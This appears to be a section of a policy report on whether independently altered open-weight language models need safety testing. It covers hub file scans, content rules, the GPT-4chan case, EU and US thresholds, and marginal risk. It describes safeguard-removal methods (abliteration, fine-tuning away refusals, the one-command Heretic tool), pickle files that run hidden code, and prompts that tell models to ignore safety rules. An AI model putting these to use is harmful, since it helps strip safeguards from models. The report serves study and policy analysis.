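Hobbyists don't have to compare an altered model with its original before publishing it. Hubs run some checks, but people can easily overestimate what these cover. A hub can check for malicious code in a file, content that breaks its rules, or harmful behaviour in the model itself. A model could pass the first two checks and still help anyone commit a crime.

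| Check | What Hugging Face does | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | Scans every file whenever someone changes the repository | An attack that the scanners don't recognise |
| Content rules | Bans certain content, and acts on reports and its own searches | A breach that nobody has noticed |
| Model behaviour | Describes no routine test in its scanning and moderation pages | Anything the model might write |

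The other hubs, GitHub, Ollama and ModelScope, aren't known to test ordinary uploads for harmful behaviour, and users shouldn't assume that they repeat Hugging Face's file scans. GitHub bans unlawful content and the use of its site for malware attacks, though security researchers may publish code that demonstrates an attack. Its code scanning tool looks for weaknesses in source code and doesn't test how a model answers. Ollama's program compares each download with a checksum, which confirms that the file arrived intact but not that it is harmless. ModelScope has to follow Chinese rules on illegal content.

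### How a weight file could run code

Developers used to share most weights as pickle files. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding data in Python, and the program that opens the file carries them out in order. One instruction can import a function, and another can run it with whatever input the file supplies.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gives a harmless example of the danger. In it, a file that holds a single sentence also contains a hidden command to print a message. Opening the file prints the message and then returns the sentence intact. An attacker could hide a password-stealing command in a model file, and the model would still load and work normally.

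The safetensors format has no such instructions. Each file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header, which lists the name, number format, shape and position of every block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights, which a program only has to copy into memory. In 2023, the security firm Trail of Bits audited the format for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

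A repository can be dangerous even if its weights are in safetensors format. Some models need their own Python code, which Hugging Face's software runs if the user agrees to trust it. Like safetensors files, GGUF files hold data rather than Python instructions, but in 2024 researchers found that a popular Python package for running GGUF models could execute code hidden in a file's chat template. The package's developers fixed the fault.

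Pickle files remain common. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (Trail of Bits, 2025) calls their use "a pervasive security issue". The firm's tool, Fickling, lets a file import only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the software that made pickle the usual format for weights, also tightened its default settings in 2025, but the change doesn't protect people using older versions.

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, users see a warning if a scanner marks any file in a repository as unsafe. The company advises the owner to remove the file, so it may still be there after the warning appears. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

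Ordinary antivirus programs don't catch pickle attacks, so Hugging Face also lists the functions that each pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones. It can do this without running the file's code. Two outside firms, Protect AI and JFrog, add their own scans. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes how Protect AI looks for attacks in pickle and other formats. JFrog tries to reduce false alarms, because, according to Hugging Face, code inside a weight file is not always malicious. Hugging Face warns that its own pickle scan is not foolproof and leaves the final check to the user.

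These scans protect the computer that loads the model. They don't test the model's behavior, so a model with careful safety tuning and one whose maker had removed every refusal would get the same result if neither file contained malicious code.

### Content rules and removals

Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy* in ConductAtlas, an archive of platform rules, the main penalties are removing or disabling access to content and suspending or closing accounts, and clear violations face "immediate action". Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories as machine learning changes.

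One passage that comes close to a safety duty requires users, before uploading, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that others could use the content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists this as a rule for Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone. The passage does not specify a test, and a developer could plausibly claim to have complied by checking the training examples.

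Most of the policy covers the content people upload, so it suits pictures and text better than models. A language model that doesn't refuse requests is not itself an illegal document, even if it would write one when asked. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found the same problem with image models. Hugging Face banned sexual content made without consent, but did not explicitly ban models that imitate real people, which produce sexual pictures only when someone asks for them. Users had moved many of these models to Hugging Face after another hub, Civitai, banned them.

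Anyone can report a repository. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the person reporting it chooses an ethical problem, a legal problem, a fault or "other" as the reason, and the report opens a public discussion on the repository. This lets the maker reply and other users add evidence, but it may deter people who don't want to draw attention to a dangerous model or argue with its maker in public.

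Hugging Face revised its policy in June 2023. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) stressed consent and promised to intervene in disputes "only when necessary". Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from the same year, says that short of removing a model, the company can make it less visible, or ask the maker to gate it or make it private. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face's head of communications said that staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, including content that users reported.

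*Unmoderated by Design*, AI Forensics' July 2026 investigation of image tools, cast doubt on how well this works. It examined Spaces, the small web applications that people run on Hugging Face. Only 3% of nearly 500 Spaces showed any sign of checking their output. Seven of nine highly ranked image editors undressed a clothed woman in response to a six-word request.

Two days later, Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face what review a Space went through before the public could use it. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), also asked about the company's reported claim that it could not technically filter requests or outputs across the whole platform. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities.

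The investigation covered image tools, so its percentages don't apply to language models. A Space is also easier to control than a downloaded model, because the hub can shut down an application that people use through its website but can't filter what someone writes with a model on their own computer.

### The removal of GPT-4chan

The best-known dispute over an independent language model on Hugging Face dates from June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on more than 100 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist and antisemitic abuse. The resulting model, GPT-4chan, wrote convincing posts in the same style. Kilcher connected it to automated accounts that posted thousands of messages on the board without disclosing that a program had written them. He also published the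 weights.

Hugging Face at first kept the model online, provided that the model card warned about its problems and the box that let visitors try the model on its page stayed switched off. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, criticised the posting experiment but thought that other researchers could learn from testing the model. After further complaints, Hugging Face restricted access and then disabled downloads. People had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times.

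Kilcher argued that nobody had shown any actual harm. He said the board was already so full of such messages that a few thousand more would hardly change it, and that a model of abusive speech might help people detect it. He also noted that GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-J on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. But the same model readily produced abuse, so the score mainly shows how little one benchmark can measure.

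Critics objected that Kilcher had experimented on people without their consent or ethical review. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher, compared this unfavourably with the rules for research on human subjects. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a letter condemning the deployment as irresponsible, which hundreds of researchers signed. The signatories thought Kilcher had shown no good reason to release this model onto a public forum, though they did not oppose all research on toxic models.

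The objection about consent is strong, but it concerns the automated accounts, which Hugging Face could not stop by removing the weights. The case for removal depended on what other people might do with the model. Disabling the page made the model harder to find but did not remove existing copies. Microsoft's later withdrawal of WizardLM-2 did not remove existing copies either.

GPT-4chan was also much easier to judge than most models, because its maker announced what was in the training data and demonstrated the model in a video. A hub has far less information when an anonymous user uploads a merge with a blank model card, and it might not notice the model until someone complains.

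### Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face

NVIDIA announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which sets these rules, for about $12.93 billion. According to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*, this consists of $11.9 billion for the company and around $1 billion in shares to keep its staff. The sale still needs regulators' approval.

The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a crucial way of distributing AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such inquiries often end without a lawsuit. Jensen Huang, who announced the deal, has since resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reported in mid-November that the companies still expected to complete the purchase in the first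 half of 2027.

Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to every model builder and not to require developers to use its chips. It also hopes to improve safety and model evaluation on the platform, but its announcement includes no new duties for people who upload models. ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the content policy by 21 October, seven weeks after the announcement. For now, small developers have the same obligations to Hugging Face as before.

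### Who counts as a provider under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a model on its provider, the person or organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A provider can be an individual, can live outside the EU and can offer the model for free. Someone who uploads their own model to Hugging Face is therefore the provider, rather than Hugging Face.

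Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A startup such as Riemann Computing probably meets this condition if people in the EU can download its model. A hobbyist who gives away a model and earns nothing from it has a good argument that they don't meet it. The answer is less clear if the hobbyist accepts donations or uses the model to advertise paid work.

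The Act's rules for models also apply only to general-purpose ones, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a model that generates text usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. That is nearly 600 times the roughly 1.7 × 10^20 operations in the final training stage of My Name is Riemann.

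A provider of a general-purpose model normally has four duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

The EU AI Act's open-source exemption frees providers of general-purpose models from having to write technical documentation for regulators and supply information to developers who build on the model. To qualify, the provider must use a licence that lets people use, study, change and share the model freely, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and models that the provider charges for.

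The Act's conditions for open source are looser than the Open Source Initiative's, so a model can qualify under the Act but not under the Initiative's definition. The Act still requires a public summary of training content, but this is often less than the Initiative asks for.

None of the four duties requires developers to test whether the model behaves harmfully. The Act requires adversarial testing only for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The open-source exemption doesn't apply to these models.

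A separate exemption covers AI systems, such as finished chatbots, released under an open-source licence. It doesn't apply to prohibited or high-risk uses, and it doesn't remove the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. A hobbyist who puts a fine-tuned model behind a public chat page may therefore have to tell users this, even though publishing the weights alone did not require it.

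### When altering a model makes someone a provider

Most small developers start from another company's model, so the Commission had to decide when changing a model makes someone the provider of a new one. Its guidelines suggest that this happens when the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Suppose a laboratory trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, the training took:

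6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

A third of this is 2.4 × 10^23. A hobbyist then fine-tunes all the weights on 50 million tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^7) = 2.4 × 10^18 operations

The hobbyist has used a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. At the speed and rental price used earlier, the fine-tuning takes 100 minutes and costs $5. Reaching the threshold would take training on 5 trillion tokens and cost about $500,000. Merging and quantization need no training, so they normally fall even further below the threshold.

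Laboratories don't always reveal how much computing they used to train a model. If the modifier can neither find nor estimate the figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. Reaching even the lower threshold would cost roughly $70,000 in processor time.

A modifier who passes the threshold has to document only the modification, including any new training data, so small developers don't have to supply information that the original laboratory has withheld. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. Its guidelines are only its interpretation of the Act, which the EU's courts could reject.

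### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. However, a person counts as a frontier developer only if they used, or plan to use, that much computing themselves, so someone who briefly fine-tunes another company's frontier model doesn't become one.

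The strictest requirements apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Smaller frontier developers must still publish some information about their models and report serious safety incidents, but very few small firms could afford to become frontier developers.

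New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, originally defined large developers by how much they spent on computing. Amendments brought it close to California's law and added the same $500 million revenue threshold. Developers should check the definitions in Illinois's SB 315 for computing and revenue thresholds before assuming that they are excluded.

The table converts the main thresholds into rent for the H100 processors in the earlier examples. It leaves out staff, data and failed runs.

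| Activity or threshold | Operations | Approximate rent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 8 billion parameters on 50 million tokens | 2.4 × 10^18 | $5 |
| General-purpose model, EU guideline | 10^23 | $210,000 |
| Modifier becomes a provider, for the 8-billion-parameter example | 2.4 × 10^23 | $500,000 |
| Presumed systemic risk, EU | 10^25 | $21 million |
| Frontier model, California | 10^26 | $210 million |

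Ordinary law applies to small developers whatever their computing budget. They can break copyright or privacy law with their training data, breach the base model's licence, or commit a crime by distributing illegal material. These laws mostly allow someone to act after a wrong has occurred, and don't require a developer to test a model with harmful requests before uploading it.

The law does not require hubs to test the models they host. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to let people report illegal content and to explain decisions to remove it. It also rules out a general obligation to monitor everything users upload.

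### The case for and against exempting small developers

Supporters of these exemptions can point to the burden of complying. A large laboratory can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff across millions of customers, while a volunteer has to do the same work in their spare time. If every fine-tune needed a formal risk report, many people would stop publishing, or would publish anonymously on a hub with fewer rules. Much of the work on models for Polish, Thai and African languages comes from groups with little money.

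A computing threshold is also easy to apply. Developers can estimate how much computing they will use before training begins, and regulators don't first have to agree on how to test whether a model is dangerous. The threshold focuses regulation on the companies that create new capabilities, which makes sense if the worst risks come from those capabilities.

The threshold is weak because computing is a poor measure of how much an alteration changes a model's behaviour. In Kadadekar's tests, quantization alone cut one small model's refusals by about 50 percentage points. A developer who deliberately removes refusals may need only a short training run. Both use so much less computing than the Commission's threshold that a stricter fraction, such as a thirtieth, would not cover them either.

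The one-third rule also gives the most freedom to people who alter the most heavily trained models. In the example above, someone could use up to 2.4 × 10^23 operations without becoming a provider. For a model that took 10^25 operations, the limit would be about 3.3 × 10^24. This makes sense for deciding who made most of the model, but not for finding the alterations most likely to make it unsafe.

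As a result, an altered model can end up with no one responsible for it. The laboratory is responsible for the model it released, but can reasonably say that it did not make the altered version. The person who altered the model has no duty to test it. A company that later builds a product on it may have duties, but those do not protect someone who runs the model at home.

A computing threshold also does not depend on how many people use a model, so it applies in the same way to lmstudio-community, whose conversions reach many users, and to a student uploading a first model.

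The arguments for exempting small developers from the duties that laboratories have, such as making formal plans for catastrophic risk, are convincing. They are much weaker when the requirement is small and fixed, such as running a cheap set of basic tests or answering yes or no to whether anyone tested the model after it was last changed.

A requirement could also depend on how widely a model is used. A hub might ask every uploader that question, but require test results only from accounts whose models pass a certain number of downloads. That would exempt most hobbyists but still cover the popular converters. The hub would need a more reliable measure of use than Hugging Face's public download counter, and a rule for models that become popular after their makers have stopped answering messages.

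## Whether missing evaluations cause harm

Most independent models reach the public without a safety test, but an untested model can still be harmless. Anyone who argues that missing tests cause harm has to establish four claims:

1. Independent models reach enough people to matter.
2. Some of them behave worse than their base models.
3. They make harm possible beyond what the base model or other sources already allow.
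4. A test would change what developers release or what users choose.

There is good evidence that some altered models behave much worse than their base models, but far less evidence that testing them would have changed anyone's decision.

### How far independent models spread

Most models on the hub have hardly any users, and a fault in a model does no harm if nobody downloads it. The argument that missing evaluations cause harm therefore depends on the few models that spread, often because other accounts convert them to different file formats.

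Researchers know most about models whose makers removed the refusals on purpose. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 such models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 converted copies, or about 2.4 per model. One account, huihui-ai, made 192 of the originals, which other people converted about 1,800 times. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies. The counts are rough because GPT-5 sorted the models and nobody checked its work by hand.

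Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, followed the links that developers declare between models and training sets, and found 11,598 models that lack safeguards. The average of 15,461 downloads per model probably overstates how widely most of them are used, because ten models, including three of Mistral's own releases, account for nearly half of the total. Only 7.91% of the models, about 920, had more than 10,000 downloads.

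Some independent models appear near the top. Four of the ten are models from EleutherAI's early years as a volunteer group, with 30 million downloads between them. A role-play model called pygmalion-6b has 3 million. Automatic requests probably inflate these numbers.

Download counts also exclude people who use a model through a website. Lin and colleagues traced 52 web services to open models without safeguards. MythoMax-L2-13b, a hobbyist's merge, was available on 18 of them. Muah.AI, a sexual role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, offered two models from the independent Dolphin family under new names, so its users couldn't easily tell which model they were talking to.

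Other evidence suggests that most people run models from the large laboratories. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes 175,000 computers running Ollama that are open to the internet. SecurityWeek reports that Llama was the most common family on them, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, and that at least 201 of them used prompts with instructions to ignore the model's safety rules. A family name doesn't show whether someone had altered the file, so some of these models could still be independent derivatives.

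### How much worse altered models behave

When developers alter a model for a harmless purpose, its safety can get worse, improve or stay about the same. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) found this among older models too. A German version of Llama 3.1 produced toxic text about as often as Meta's version (4.0% against 4.1%), and a Chinese version did so slightly more often (5.5%).

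Deliberate changes have much larger effects. Lin and colleagues gave harmful requests to models without safeguards and to the original models. One method they examined, abliteration, finds and suppresses the pattern of internal activity that leads a model to refuse.

| How the maker altered the model | Harmful requests the base model answered | Harmful requests the altered model answered |
|---|---|---|
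| Training on harmful examples, or on examples with the refusals taken out | 20.61% | 77.58% |
| Abliteration | 12.51% | 68.03% |
| Merging | 62.46% | 65.82% |
| Compression, mostly quantization | 71.90% | 68.11% |

In the last two rows, most of the base models already answered harmful requests, so merging and compression mainly preserved that behaviour. The researchers tested only models they had already classified as lacking safeguards. The table therefore shows how large the change can be, but not how often it happens across the hub.

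### What an altered model adds to existing risks

A model that answers harmful requests may still add little danger if people can easily get the same help elsewhere. The added danger is called marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. They propose six steps for assessing it:

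1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it isn't enough to show that open models add risk.

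They also tried the method themselves and judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, but image generators make those images, so the finding is not evidence about language models.

The low estimate for software flaws dates from February 2024 and assumes that defenders will keep better tools than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Mozilla put the gap at about four months in September 2026. The assessment needs repeating as open models improve.

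According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency recommended that the government prepare to monitor open models and act if they became more dangerous.

The marginal risk of a derivative depends heavily on what it is compared with. If a hobbyist publishes a Qwen model with its refusals removed, it will answer many more harmful requests than the original, but it gives little extra help to someone who could have removed the refusals themselves. Researchers undid the safety tuning of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200. Since November 2025, a free tool called Heretic has let users remove a model's refusals with a single command.

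10a Labs estimates that makers published about 89 new unrestricted models a month before Heretic and 338 a month afterwards. Heretic probably also reduced the risk that each new model adds, because more people can now make their own and because another unrestricted copy of the same Qwen model adds almost no risk when many already exist.

Ready-made copies may still matter to people with less skill or patience. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications using unrestricted models began to rise quickly in mid-2025, before Heretic appeared but around the time Ollama made such models easier to install. The timing doesn't prove that easier installation caused the rise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers some support for the idea that easy access matters. It describes removing models from hubs as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although determined ones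 can find other copies.

The report also warns that small increases in risk can add up. If each of 50 successive releases raised the total risk by 1%, the total would end up 64% higher, even if every release seemed acceptable on its own. This concern applies more to a series of increasingly capable base models than to many similar derivatives of one model.

For severe misuse, the most useful test therefore measures what a model can do after someone has removed its safety tuning, and the original laboratory can run it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such tests among its priorities for open-weight models. OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss models to perform harmful tasks and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability. A result like this covers most later derivatives, but not those that gain dangerous knowledge from new training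 data.

Marginal risk in this sense covers only intentional misuse. For accidental harm, the relevant comparison is with the model the person would otherwise have used. If a poorly tuned chatbot harms someone who turns to it for emotional support, that harm is no smaller because a criminal could have altered the original model anyway.

### Documented harms

The closest documented case is a Belgian man's death by suicide in 2023. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) reports that he had become very anxious about the environment and talked for several weeks to a chatbot called Eliza. Despite the headline, the chatbot used EleutherAI's GPT-J, which the app's maker, Chai Research, had fine-tuned. The man's widow said he would still be alive without those conversations. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) reports that, according to her and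 the chat logs she supplied, the chatbot encouraged him to kill himself.

Chai had only a handful of employees, according to a newspaper report translated in *chatbot convinces belgian to commit suicide*, so it was probably small enough to count as an independent developer. But the man used an app, which the company could monitor and change, rather than a model he had downloaded. In a statement to Vice, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, one of Chai's founders said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai had tuned the chatbot to be more emotional and engaging. Nobody can know whether the man would have lived if he had never used the app.

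A basic test would have exposed the fault, because the app described methods of suicide with very little prompting when Vice's reporters tried it. Chai said it had tried to limit such answers and had added a crisis feature, but the chatbot still described these methods. A company that tests its model also has to fix the faults it finds and test again.

A second case involves models that hobbyists probably made. In March 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) found about 400 llama.cpp servers open to the internet, and 117 of them exposed what users had written. Three ran sexual role-play chatbots based on Midnight-Rose-70B, magnum-72b and L3.3-Nevoria-R1-70b. UpGuard doesn't say who made these models, but the names match hobbyists' merges and fine-tunes on Hugging Face. In 24 hours, two of the servers handled 952 different messages across 108 scenarios, five of which sexualised fictional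 children. No real children were involved, but such text may be illegal in some countries. UpGuard didn't test whether the original models would have refused.

The AI Incident Database lists Meta and the people running the servers as the developers in this case, and leaves out whoever made the altered models. Someone searching its records for harm from independent models could easily miss the case. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that harm is rare.

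Evidence about crime is less direct. Lin and colleagues cite reports that GPT-J powered WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, but GPT-J never had any safety tuning to lose. They also found 32 listings related to unrestricted models on three underground forums. 10a Labs classified 411 of 1,643 applications on GitHub, a quarter of them, as malicious by design. But people had bookmarked the applications only about seven times each on average, and publishing a malicious program doesn't mean anyone has used it to commit a crime.

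None of these cases shows that a missing test caused an injury. The Belgian case comes closest, because a short test would have revealed the kind of answer the man's widow described.

### Who a test could help

A safety test would affect careless developers, misled users and people who want a harmful model in different ways, though people who argue about untested models often treat all three as one problem.

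| Person | What goes wrong | What a test could change |
|---|---|---|
| A careless developer | Improves a model's Polish and weakens its refusals without noticing | The developer could repair the model, add a warning or decide not to publish it |
| A user misled by a model card | Assumes that the original model's safety results still apply | The user could choose another model or add a content filter |
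| Someone who wants a harmful model | Looks for a model that answers everything | Very little, and the results might help them choose |

Careless developers have the most to gain from testing, because they didn't intend the faults it would reveal and can often fix them. Basic tests cost about $15, and several methods can restore some of the lost refusals. It is less certain that developers would act on a bad result, since a hobbyist working alone has no review board like Microsoft's to block a release.

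A published result helps users only if they open the model's page and care about what they read there. Among the popular models that Chae and colleagues studied, those with more safety wording did not get more downloads, which is weak evidence that users don't favour such models.

Companies that build products may be more attentive to test results. In a Mozilla survey of 1,411 developers, 18% said they had difficulty evaluating or comparing models, and 26% had concerns about security, privacy or compliance. These developers could use test results, but the survey doesn't show that they would choose a safer model over a more capable one.

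A low refusal rate attracts people who want an unrestricted model. Venice.ai, a paid service, commissioned such a model from the creator of Dolphin and reports that it refuses only 2.2% of the time. Other accounts made 73 converted copies of the model. A public table of refusal rates could show people with bad intentions which models to download, although many makers already put "uncensored" in the name.

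Wanting such a model does not prove bad intentions. 10a Labs classified three quarters of the applications it found as ambiguous, meaning people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes. A security researcher may need a model that will explain an attack, and a novelist may want one that can write a violent scene.

### The benefits of independent release

Independent developers often work on languages that large companies neglect. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them. Volunteers have adapted language models, which process text rather than speech, to Polish and several African languages for similar reasons. Many of these versions probably wouldn't exist if volunteers could not alter and publish existing models.

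People can also run a downloaded model without sending their text to a company. A clinic could use one to summarise patient notes, and someone without a reliable internet connection could use one offline. Independent developers make this easier by converting large models to run on ordinary computers.

Public weights let outsiders look for faults that the original developer missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this raises the chance that someone will find a harmful flaw, but doesn't guarantee it. The studies of quantization and fine-tuning in earlier sections depended on researchers being able to download and change models. Kapoor and colleagues add that research on toxic speech may need a model without filters, and that companies make results harder to repeat when they retire closed models.

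Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open models let more people decide what a model should and shouldn't say, instead of leaving a few companies to set those limits for everyone. This is a reasonable argument for letting people change a model's refusals, but it doesn't justify hiding the change from whoever downloads the model next.

Most of these benefits are compatible with testing. A developer can check how a Polish model responds to dangerous requests without making it less useful, and publishing the results would make outside scrutiny easier. The difficulty is the burden that compulsory testing would impose.

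### What compulsory testing would cost

If the makers of all 530,000 models added between January and August 2026 had run the basic tests, they would have spent about $8 million on computing and about 1.8 million hours checking answers by hand, roughly a year's work for 1,000 people. Some of those models don't generate text and wouldn't need the tests, but most of the effort would still have gone into models that hardly anyone uses.

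Testing only the roughly 44,000 models that receive nearly all downloads would still cost about $660,000 and take 150,000 hours, but it would cover far more users per hour than testing every model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers of open-weight models should evaluate the risks before release to avoid catastrophic harm. Such evaluation matters much more for a laboratory releasing a powerful new model than for someone adjusting the tone of a small, already public one. A compulsory test would do little to stop people who want to spread harmful models, because they could ignore the rule, falsify the results or move to another hub.

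Safety testing could be most difficult for developers working in small languages. Because many public safety tests are only in English, a volunteer group would have to translate the prompts, check that they still made sense and find people who could judge the answers. A hub or public body could pay for a shared test set in each language, so that groups would not each have to write their own.
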